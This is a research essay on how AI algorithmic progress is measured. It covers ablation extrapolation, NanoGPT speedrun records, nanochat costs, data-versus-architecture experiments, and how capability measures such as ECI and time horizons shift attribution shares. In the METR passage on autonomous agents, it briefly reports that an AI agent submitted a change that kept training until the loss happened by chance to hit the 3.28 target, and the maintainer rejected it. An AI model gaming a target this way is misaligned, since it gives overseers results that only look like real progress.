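The scale of the 2017 Transformer lies between the small experiments and 2023 compute, so it allows one rough check of the extrapolation. The first version's curves imply an advantage of about 91× at that scale, while Sanderson and colleagues get 20–50× from the published training costs. Ho and colleagues' statistical fit put the advantage at 7.2×, averaged over models of many sizes. The extrapolation seems too high even a few orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, although translation and general text prediction are different tasks.

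The team ran no experiments on data. Their 3× comes from a study that found most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the researchers claimed 10× for their own new dataset. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found a 12.0× gain from data and 3.7× from model design between 2019 and 2025, at 10^19 FLOP. Data gains may also depend on scale, and could shrink or grow as compute increases. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improved small runs but helped less with more compute, until it was best not to filter.

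The experiments also leave out post-training. Within pretraining, they measure compute savings, so they undervalue changes such as RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which save little compute but make large runs less likely to fail. Rotary encoding's 1.44× gain may be larger or smaller on long documents, because the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens.

### Comparing each model with a recent one

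Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve software so quickly that progress accelerates even though the supply of chips barely grows. Forecasters often judge whether this could happen from a ratio called r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs such as labor. If larger training runs produced part of the past efficiency gain, estimates of r based on that gain are too high for a period when runs cannot grow much.

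Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the error is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, against their own recent methods. Compute grows little in that time, whereas a comparison between today's models and LSTMs spans more than a decade of compute growth.

In a hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3×. To hold compute fixed, it would train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model. That is a gain of 2.5×, so scale-dependence inflated the reported gain only slightly.

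Gundlach and colleagues' exponents suggest that the example is reasonable. Even for the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, by far the largest change they studied, tripling compute would multiply the gain by only about 1.5. Frontier training runs grow about 5× a year, which would multiply it by nearly 1.9. The gains from most new techniques should depend less on scale, so an annual comparison would usually be off by less.

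The argument still depends on a guess about how companies calculate their figures, and Davidson asks them to publish the comparison at fixed compute. Publishing it would be valuable because outsiders can't reproduce it. The comparison could be expensive, since testing it directly means repeating a training run of last year's size with this year's methods. Estimating the result from smaller runs would cost less, but it would bring back some of the extrapolation problem.

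A comparison at fixed compute cannot show whether researchers needed large experiments to find the new method. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may look worse than existing ones in small tests but do better at scale, so a company without much compute would discard them. Davidson argued earlier that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford runs near the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago.

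Forethought thinks scale-dependence could make an explosion either more or less likely. If larger runs make new kinds of algorithms workable, the past is a poor guide to how many algorithms remain to be found at a given scale. An explosion that began after training runs reached 10^32 FLOP might be able to draw on many improvements that would be useless at 10^27.

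## Retraining old models with modern methods, and training speedruns

Gundlach and colleagues had to rebuild and tune the older methods themselves. Other researchers take the score from a past training run as a target, reach it with current methods, and compare the compute, time or money the two runs took. This requires no extrapolation because both runs were carried out. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of individual improvements, and the target is easy by current standards because an earlier generation of models had to be able to reach it.

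### Two early comparisons

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, measured how much compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 a newer network could do it with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. That is 1.68× a year, the figure Amodei later quoted from his team's work. Moore's law would have given about 11× between 2012 and 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2.5× a year is faster, probably in part because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and compute requirements fell much faster for harder ones.

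In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt a network of fewer than 10,000 parameters that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It misread 82 of about 2,000 test digits. Karpathy then kept the network's size but changed the loss function, the optimizer and the function inside each layer, and added slightly shifted copies of the training images. The errors fell to 32, a cut of about 60%. This is not a compute-equivalent gain, because Karpathy also trained for more passes through the images, and nobody knows how much compute the 1989 method would have needed to get down to 32 errors, or whether it could have.

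### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to hit one such target as fast as possible. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenged contestants to use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus. Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes in May 2024, when he replicated the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, so the winning models are much better than those in the ablation experiments but still far worse than Chinchilla.

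Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens, so they cannot gain speed from better data or a better tokenizer. One contestant reached 2.77 minutes in January 2025 with a tokenizer that nearly halved the vocabulary, and Jordan listed the run separately because it broke the rule. Contestants must also submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target, and they may not use certain compiler settings that cut training time by about three seconds but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

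| Change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding (June 2024) | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43× |
| Muon optimizer (October 2024) | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26× |
| New layer functions and starting values (October 2024) | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47× |
| FlexAttention (November 2024) | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.43× |
| 56 smaller records (February 2025 to March 2026) | 3.0 min | 1.43 min | 2.1× |
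| N-gram hints (October 2026) | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0× |

Muon, an optimizer, is the contest's best-known invention. Optimizers usually change a layer's weights a lot in a few directions and barely at all in the rest. Muon rescales each change so that it is about equally large in every direction. Jordan estimates that a model then learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as it does with the Adam optimizer, for less than 2% extra running time.

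Most later records saved a second or two. *Attention heads*, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens, often end up using only the previous one, which *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes as an inefficient use of attention. A "smear" step now does this job with little compute by passing each token's information forward one position, which cut the record from 153.9 to 152.8 seconds.

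Up to early 2025, nearly all of the gain came from learning more per token. The three-minute record was 15 times faster than Karpathy's replication and used about 14 times fewer tokens, 0.73 billion instead of 10 billion. Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study, extended the comparison to 2026 in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. He had AI models sort the records by type and estimate the FLOP behind each one. Architecture changes contributed the most. Changes that saved time without saving FLOP, such as faster code or lower-precision arithmetic, added only about 1.1× over the whole contest, partly because Karpathy's 2024 code was already fast.

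The yearly rate depends on the start date. Contestants went from 45 minutes to 1.43 in 22 months, a 31× speedup, or about 6.5× a year. But the baseline used GPT-2's design, and contestants began by adding methods that others had published since 2019. Gundlach therefore counts seven years of progress, which gives about 1.6× a year in FLOP. His ablation experiments gave almost the same rate for models trained with around 10^18 FLOP, a match he admits is suspiciously close. But for 2019–2023, which both studies cover, the total gain is 2.85× based on the experiments and 6.8× at the speedrun rate.

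Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the network hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. Measured from 2019 as before, this one submission raises the yearly speedup from about 1.7× to 2.2×. This kind of gain is also the least likely to matter elsewhere. A model with a perplexity of 27 still misses many common phrases, so looking them up probably helps it far more than it would help a large model that has already learned them.

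### What the records took in human and AI work

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Of the 31× total speedup, techniques imported from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and inventions 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature, cut the time by 30%, and the contestant essentially just had to switch to it. METR made these judgments with the help of an AI model, so the categories are rough, but the contest's early speed gains clearly came from catching up with existing methods.

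In July 2026 METR estimated the cost of this progress. Two frequent contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' recollections. For records since January 2025, this gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Earlier records cost only about $200 per 1%, because other people had already done the research.

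The labor needed for each 1% speedup changed surprisingly little while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR doubted that this would hold over a wider range, and Brunborg's result supports that doubt. At 16 hours per 1%, a sixfold speedup would take about 2,900 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. The estimate also leaves out the labor spent on upstream research, and contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

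AI agents have improved quickly at training speedruns. In mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known improvements even with hints. By April 2026, the official history credited four records jointly to agents and people. METR rated none of the four as deep, though one agent discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months.

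METR then let six models work alone from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for AI use and chips. After retesting, Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR summarizes results like these with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress. Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300. That estimate depends on how much humans spend to get a 1% improvement. It would be $120 if they spend $1,000 and $14,400 if they spend $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two newer models' ideas were good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected one that kept training until the loss happened to reach 3.28.

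BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* describes an automated system from the company Recursive that cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports a larger test on a different track, which counts training steps instead of time. The company ran 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents started from a much less polished recipe than METR's did, so this result does not show that agents can now match people at improving the record itself.

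### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat project compares the cost of matching GPT-2 when everything can change, including the chips and the training text, which the speedrun keeps fixed. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 machines for 168 hours, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 an hour per machine. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy beat that model's CORE score, which combines 22 sets of test questions, after about three hours of training on a machine with eight H100s. The machine rents for $24 an hour, so the total was $73. Karpathy noted that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

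The cost fell about 590-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. The $73 figure is already out of date, because Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* lists later runs as short as 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same rental price. The biggest reduction, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from a new training dataset, and the next one used changes that an AI agent had found.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggested that the 600× might divide into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations that make the code run faster, and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600 and says he did not check them in detail, so the fact that they match the total is not evidence for any of them.

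Published figures allow a partial check. Nanochat's documentation on Mintlify lists 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the $73 run. Karpathy thinks GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is 9 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens). Rental prices and the chips' advertised 16-bit speeds show how much hardware costs fell. The rest of the savings must come from using the chips better, with utilization rising from about 11% to 50%.

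| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | From FLOP and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 6.3× |
| Fewer operations (learning algorithms and data) | 40× | 21× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| Total | 600× | about 590× |

The hardware figures agree. The other two rows depend on how many tokens GPT-2 was trained on, an estimate Gundlach thinks could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the number was about 190 billion, Byrnes's split would fit almost exactly. Either way, software accounts for about 95× to 100×, or 1.9× a year. The FLOP count doesn't show how much of this came from learning algorithms and how much from data, so the 5× and the 8× remain guesses. Gundlach estimates that better text alone accounts for 2–4×, with further savings from not repeating the same text many times.

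Estimates of the gain from using the chips more efficiently vary far more. METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach both find FLOP savings of about 1.6–1.7× a year since 2019, but Whitfill gets a total speedup of 707× on fixed hardware, while Gundlach gets a cost reduction of about 75×. That leaves a gain from faster execution of roughly 20× in Whitfill's estimate and about 2× in Gundlach's. The 2× looks low because Gundlach's calculation assumes the H100 runs at about twice its normal 16-bit speed. At the normal speed, hardware accounts for less of the saving and faster execution for 4× or more, close to the 4.5× in the table.

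Measuring progress in dollars or hours mixes hardware improvements with software improvements. Later nanochat runs use 8-bit training, and as in Byrnes's quantization example, it is unclear whether to credit the gains to the chip or the code.

### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

Jordan tested a scaled-up version of the October 2024 speedrun recipe once, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, at 40% of the cost of Karpathy's replication. On the small model, the recipe was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline, so most of the gain remained at twelve times the size. Gundlach also found similar gains on the contest's small and medium tracks, though they were slightly larger for the smaller model.

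These models are tiny compared with frontier systems. Muon carried over to large models, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, both adopted it. Jordan expects that other tricks won't carry over, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping its output scores. Gundlach adds that some settings work only at one size. He had found strong scale dependence for the Transformer but saw none in the speedrun, which is one reason to expect the speedrun to understate progress in large runs.

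Epoch AI's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 reverses the design at a much larger scale. It holds compute fixed at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and measures the change in MMLU score. Epoch AI converted that change into a compute-equivalent gain using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The resulting estimate of 2–5× a year compounds to between about 40× and 4,000× over the little more than five years between the two models.

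This estimate has errors in both directions. OpenAI's larger models also had better software than GPT-3, so the relationship attributes some of software's gains to compute. In the other direction, part of gpt-oss-20b's higher score comes from reasoning at inference, and developers had had access to MMLU's questions since 2020.

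## Experiments that separate data from model design

The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 shows that software improved, but not whether OpenAI gained more from better text or from a better network. Most of the estimates so far have the same limitation because they rely on a model's score, date and training compute. Halving the compute needed for a score by cleaning the corpus looks the same in those figures as halving it with a new optimizer. Published models are little help because, as *DataDecide* (2025) notes, their developers change the data, the optimizer and the design at once.

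Loss is a poor way to compare corpora. Some text is easier to predict, so each corpus has its own irreducible loss, the E in the Hoffmann formula. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study whose estimates of E on two web corpora ranged from 1.68 to 2.01. That range is several times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, so a model could have the lower loss just because its developer trained and tested it on more predictable text. Testing every model on one fixed text favors the corpus that most resembles the test, as the GPT-3 reimplementation with added Wikipedia text showed. A fair comparison needs task scores from old designs trained on new text and new designs trained on old text.

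### Millidge's case for data

Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a reason to think data may help explain software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so software progress of 10× a year would imply a roughly million-fold gain between them. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. In Millidge's view, the few recent algorithmic changes with a large effect were mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and both depend heavily on their datasets. Millidge considered the effects of other changes, such as the Muon optimizer and better ways of dividing work among a model's expert subnetworks, much smaller.

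The main example is a comparison of two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2. Millidge considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Qwen3's corpus was also larger and took more compute to process, so part of the difference is due to compute.

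Millidge also cites what developers pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training examples, each had around $1 billion in revenue, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions, answers and worked reasoning for them. Other contractors copy websites such as Airbnb and Amazon so that models can practice using them. Anson Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Companies would hardly pay this much for data that didn't help, but we can't tell from their spending how much compute the data saved. Much of the money goes to post-training, which most estimates of software progress barely capture.

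Ho thinks, with some doubts, that better data probably accounts for most of the measured software progress, and calls Millidge's argument the best one for this view. Some studies provide evidence against it, because they tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. In its favor, Ho notes that capabilities rose over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Better data explains that more easily than algorithms that need larger training runs to show their benefits.

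Millidge called the essay "theoretically just vibes" and proposed a test: train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets would matter more than the designs.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han ran a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, starting values and learning-rate schedule) and one public corpus. The 2019 pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 pair was OLMo-2, an open model, and the English part of Ultra-FineWeb, about a trillion tokens. A small classifier selected that text from a larger web collection (*Ultra-FineWeb*, 2025).

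They trained all 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. To draw curves of score against compute, they used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with at least three runs for each point. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its training corpus. Loss is a fair way to compare models trained on the same corpus. To compare corpora, they used OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Every model used the same tokenizer.

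Patel and Han read the compute-equivalent gains off the curves of score against compute.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Newer corpus | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Both together | 1.57× | about 15× |

The gain from data was therefore 3.24 times the gain from model design. Data would account for about two-thirds of the orders of magnitude if the two gains multiplied, but the product of 12.0 and 3.7 is about 44 and the measured joint gain is only 15. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, data's share again depends on which change comes first. Changing the corpus first leaves 1.25× for the recipe, so data gets 92% of the orders of magnitude. Changing the recipe first leaves about 4× for the corpus, and data's share falls to 52%.

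This overlap is hard to see in the result Patel and Han emphasize, that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. They fitted the 49 scores with one number for each recipe and one for each corpus, and these additive effects explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% includes noise, since each combination had only one run. Both findings can be right because the fit concerns test scores at a single budget, while converting scores into compute uses the whole curve. A one-point gain on the test can correspond to more compute at one scale than at another.

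The choice of test also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus from 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect coding tests would give very different numbers. One recipe, GPT-NeoX, did better than GPT-2 at the smaller budgets but worse at the largest. They had to extrapolate the gains for both the Pile and GPT-NeoX.

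The 3.7× for model design may be too low. Hans Gundlach found a gain of 1.6× a year in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the text is also fixed. Over six years that would come to about 17×, more than the gain from data. His rate is probably high for ordinary training, because the contest rewards extensive tuning toward one target. But Patel and Han could tune only a little, and they expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars. Estimates of the gain from data also differ. Estimates of the contribution from better text to nanochat's match with GPT-2 ranged from 2–4× to 8×, all below 12×.

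### What changes in larger runs

Patel and Han argue that seven years of model research still mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, the corrections made during training can become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Many design changes solve one of these problems without reducing the FLOP needed for a small run.

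Millidge has made the same argument about model design. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) rejects the idea that this research is mostly a search for tweaks that lower the loss a little. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions for large-scale training, such as an optimizer that keeps working as runs grow, and states that scaling became possible only in the era of the Adam optimizer. Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller-scale example. They measured a modest 1.67× gain from AdamW, a variant of Adam, but found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with plain gradient descent once it processed more than 128 sequences at a time. Developers spread a large run over many chips by processing many sequences at once, so an optimizer with this limit could not use a large cluster well. The 1.67× figure leaves out this benefit of the better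 optimizer, which a division of progress would count as growth in compute.

The gain from better data could also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large model can still learn from the useful parts of poorer text. Large runs also need more text than a strict filter leaves. Patel and Han describe pretraining runs on hundreds of trillions of tokens. A run on 100 trillion would have to repeat the English part of Ultra-FineWeb about 100 times, and they note that dozens of repetitions give worse results than a larger corpus of lower average quality. The Ultra-FineWeb team's evidence that its corpus beats its rivals comes from small models.

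Conversely, small runs can understate the gain from newer datasets. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even the largest of Patel and Han's runs would not have used up OpenWebText. A run on a trillion tokens would have to repeat it more than 100 times. The 2019 corpus would then perform much worse, and the gain from the larger modern ones would grow. For the same reason, Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. Better data selection might also change the slope of the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues cite research in which, with the right rule for discarding examples, error fell exponentially instead of following a power law.

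The best check at larger scale is DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of pretraining corpora by Li and colleagues. Its runs used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, 10 to 1,000 times more than Patel and Han's largest. Gundlach and colleagues take both of their data figures from it: a spread of at most 3× among most older web corpora, and the developers' claim of 10× for their own new corpus, DCLM-Baseline.

These figures are more consistent with the 12.0× than they first appear, because the 10× and the 12.0× both include gains from recent filtering methods and the 3× does not. This is some evidence that the gain from filtering persists well beyond 10^19 FLOP. However, the 10× is the developers' estimate for their own product, and frontier runs use at least 1,000 times more compute than the largest of these experiments.

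Gundlach and colleagues' total, which leaves data out, differs 6.5-fold from the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Data could account for the whole gap, since DataComp-LM's gains range from 3- to 10-fold. But those gains are based on task scores, while Ho and colleagues measured perplexity, so the numbers can't simply be multiplied.

### Synthetic data and distillation at the frontier

Patel and Han mostly tested filtering. Most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they tried neither synthetic text nor examples written by experts. They confirmed Millidge's bet, but with a different kind of data from the kind he emphasized. Filtering is also limited by the stock of existing text. If it produced most of the past gain, pretraining progress could stall unless developers find or generate more good text. Patel and Han have no particular reason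 to expect a stall, but they did not investigate whether synthetic data can prevent one. It is also unclear whether a developer with a small, excellent corpus does better to generate variations on it or to train on it several times.

Synthetic data is harder to classify than filtered data. A better method of generating it could count as an algorithm, the text it produces is data, and the model that writes the text took compute to train. If that model is larger than the one learning from its text, this is a form of distillation, with the same problem of uncounted compute. Microsoft's Phi models, which Millidge and Anson Ho both use as examples, learned largely from synthetic text and did well for their size. Their results show that such data can replace a lot of a small model's training compute, but not that it saves compute overall.

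Distillation probably matters most for small models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason that the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen about 3× a year. Byrnes also thinks that better data is almost certainly improving the best models on benchmarks and real tasks, though probably not on perplexity. He infers this from the billions of dollars that companies spend on data, but he does not know how large the effect is. Distillation may also contribute to frontier models. Anson Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, but this is speculation.

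Companies keep most of the evidence private. Outsiders do not know how much of a frontier model's training text is synthetic, which models generated it, or how well the model would have done without it. They also cannot test Millidge's clearest thought experiment, a model of GPT-4's size trained on data of GPT-3's quality, because OpenAI never released such a model and probably never trained one. Patel and Han suggest comparing what companies spend on data with what they spend on compute and researchers. That would show how much developers value data, which is easier to learn than how much data contributes.

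The answer would also affect forecasts of automated AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of improvements made to pretraining text in the past by training models on different versions of a corpus and keeping the best version. Anson Ho raises a similar possibility for reinforcement learning, where AI systems might make rapid progress just by building better environments. If so, a shortage of compute for larger training runs would slow software progress less than the experiments on scale-dependent algorithms suggest. Ho cautions that gains from data could also depend on scale.

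## How the choice of capability measure changes the shares

Patel and Han expected their results to look different on coding tests. Every attempt to divide up progress depends on the choice of capability measure in this way. Even an analyst who knew exactly how much effective compute each input had added would get different shares from different measures, because some measures barely respond to some inputs, and the same improvement can change a score a lot at one level and hardly at all at another.

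### What each measure can register

Loss falls when a developer adds pretraining compute, improves the architecture, or trains on text that resembles the test text. It hardly reflects gains from post-training, so the loss-based estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining.

Benchmark accuracy reflects gains from post-training and longer reasoning, but only in the skills the benchmark covers. The ECI and the time horizon cover more skills and a wider range of difficulty. None of these measures includes the cost of an answer. If a company finds a way to run the same model at a tenth of the cost, the price of a given score can fall tenfold while the model's ECI stays the same.

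| Measure | Better or larger pretraining | Post-training | Longer reasoning | Cheaper running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes | Almost none | No | No |
| Accuracy on one benchmark | Within the test's range | If the test covers the skill | Yes | No |
| ECI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price at fixed quality | If a cheaper model then reaches the score | If a cheaper model then reaches the score | Can raise or lower it | Yes |

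### How the ECI is built

The ECI borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and α determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

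Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale using two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends give little information about a model's capability. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release dates, so an analyst attributing progress can compare the ECI with compute without having assumed a relationship between them.

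A single number still hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but recalculates the models' capabilities from one field's benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra's mathematics score was 170, so an analyst who used the mathematics version would have more progress to explain than one who used the software version.

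### How the time horizon is built

METR's time horizon is based on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, timed people with relevant expertise on a mix of software and research tasks, then ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

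The capability score and the time horizon mostly agree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The fitted conversion gives a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A study that divides up growth in the time horizon would give too much credit to whatever improved while models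 were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

Errors in human completion times affect the trend in time horizons less than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats failed human attempts and uncertain estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not affect the growth rate if people of the same skill attempted every task, but it would if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler needs data from METR to test whether they did.

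### One set of improvements, several shares

If compute grows by 3 orders of magnitude and better algorithms add 1 more, algorithms account for 25% of the growth in effective compute, whichever input the analyst counts first.

Now suppose the analyst measures loss, which starts at 1 and falls as C^−0.1, where C is effective compute. Algorithms alone would cut it to 0.794, compute alone to 0.501, and both together to 0.398, a total fall of 0.602. If algorithms are counted first, they get 0.206 of that fall, or 34%. If compute is counted first, algorithms get the remaining 0.103, or 17%. The Shapley value averages the two, which gives algorithms 26%. Adding an irreducible loss E would not change these shares, because it cancels out of every difference.

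On a benchmark, accuracy might instead follow 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 3.5))), where x is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute added. The score starts at 0.1%. Algorithms alone raise it to 0.7%, compute alone to 27%, and both together to 73%. Algorithms account for 1% of the gain if they are added first, 63% if they are added last, and 32% by Shapley value, which averages the two orders.

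| Measure | Algorithms first | Algorithms last | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude of effective compute | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Loss | 34% | 17% | 26% |
| Hard benchmark (50% score at x = 3.5) | 1% | 63% | 32% |
| Easier benchmark (50% score at x = 1.5) | 23% | 4% | 14% |
| Time horizon in hours | 1% | 75% | 38% |

The last row assumes that the time horizon quadruples with each order of magnitude of effective compute, roughly as the slopes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply. On a logarithmic axis, as METR usually plots it, the algorithms' share would return to 25% in either order. Their share of the ECI would also be 25% if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The paper's main estimate of software progress assumes this linear relationship, so an ECI share from that method cannot be independent evidence that the orders-of-magnitude share is right.

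When capability is measured by loss, which has diminishing returns, the input added first gets more credit. The input added last gets more credit when the measure is a hard benchmark score or a time horizon in hours, because both rise slowly at first and then steeply.

### Saturated benchmarks and pass marks

The easier benchmark in the table is saturated. Compute alone raises the score from 5% to 95%, and algorithms can add only 4 more points because the score is already near its maximum. Some benchmarks saturate below 100% because they contain wrong answers.

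In practice, heavy spending on reinforcement learning came after years of growth in pretraining. If progress is measured on a benchmark that the best models had nearly solved by 2023, most of the credit therefore goes to pretraining. If it is measured on one where every model scored near zero until 2024, most of the credit goes to whatever came afterward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them.

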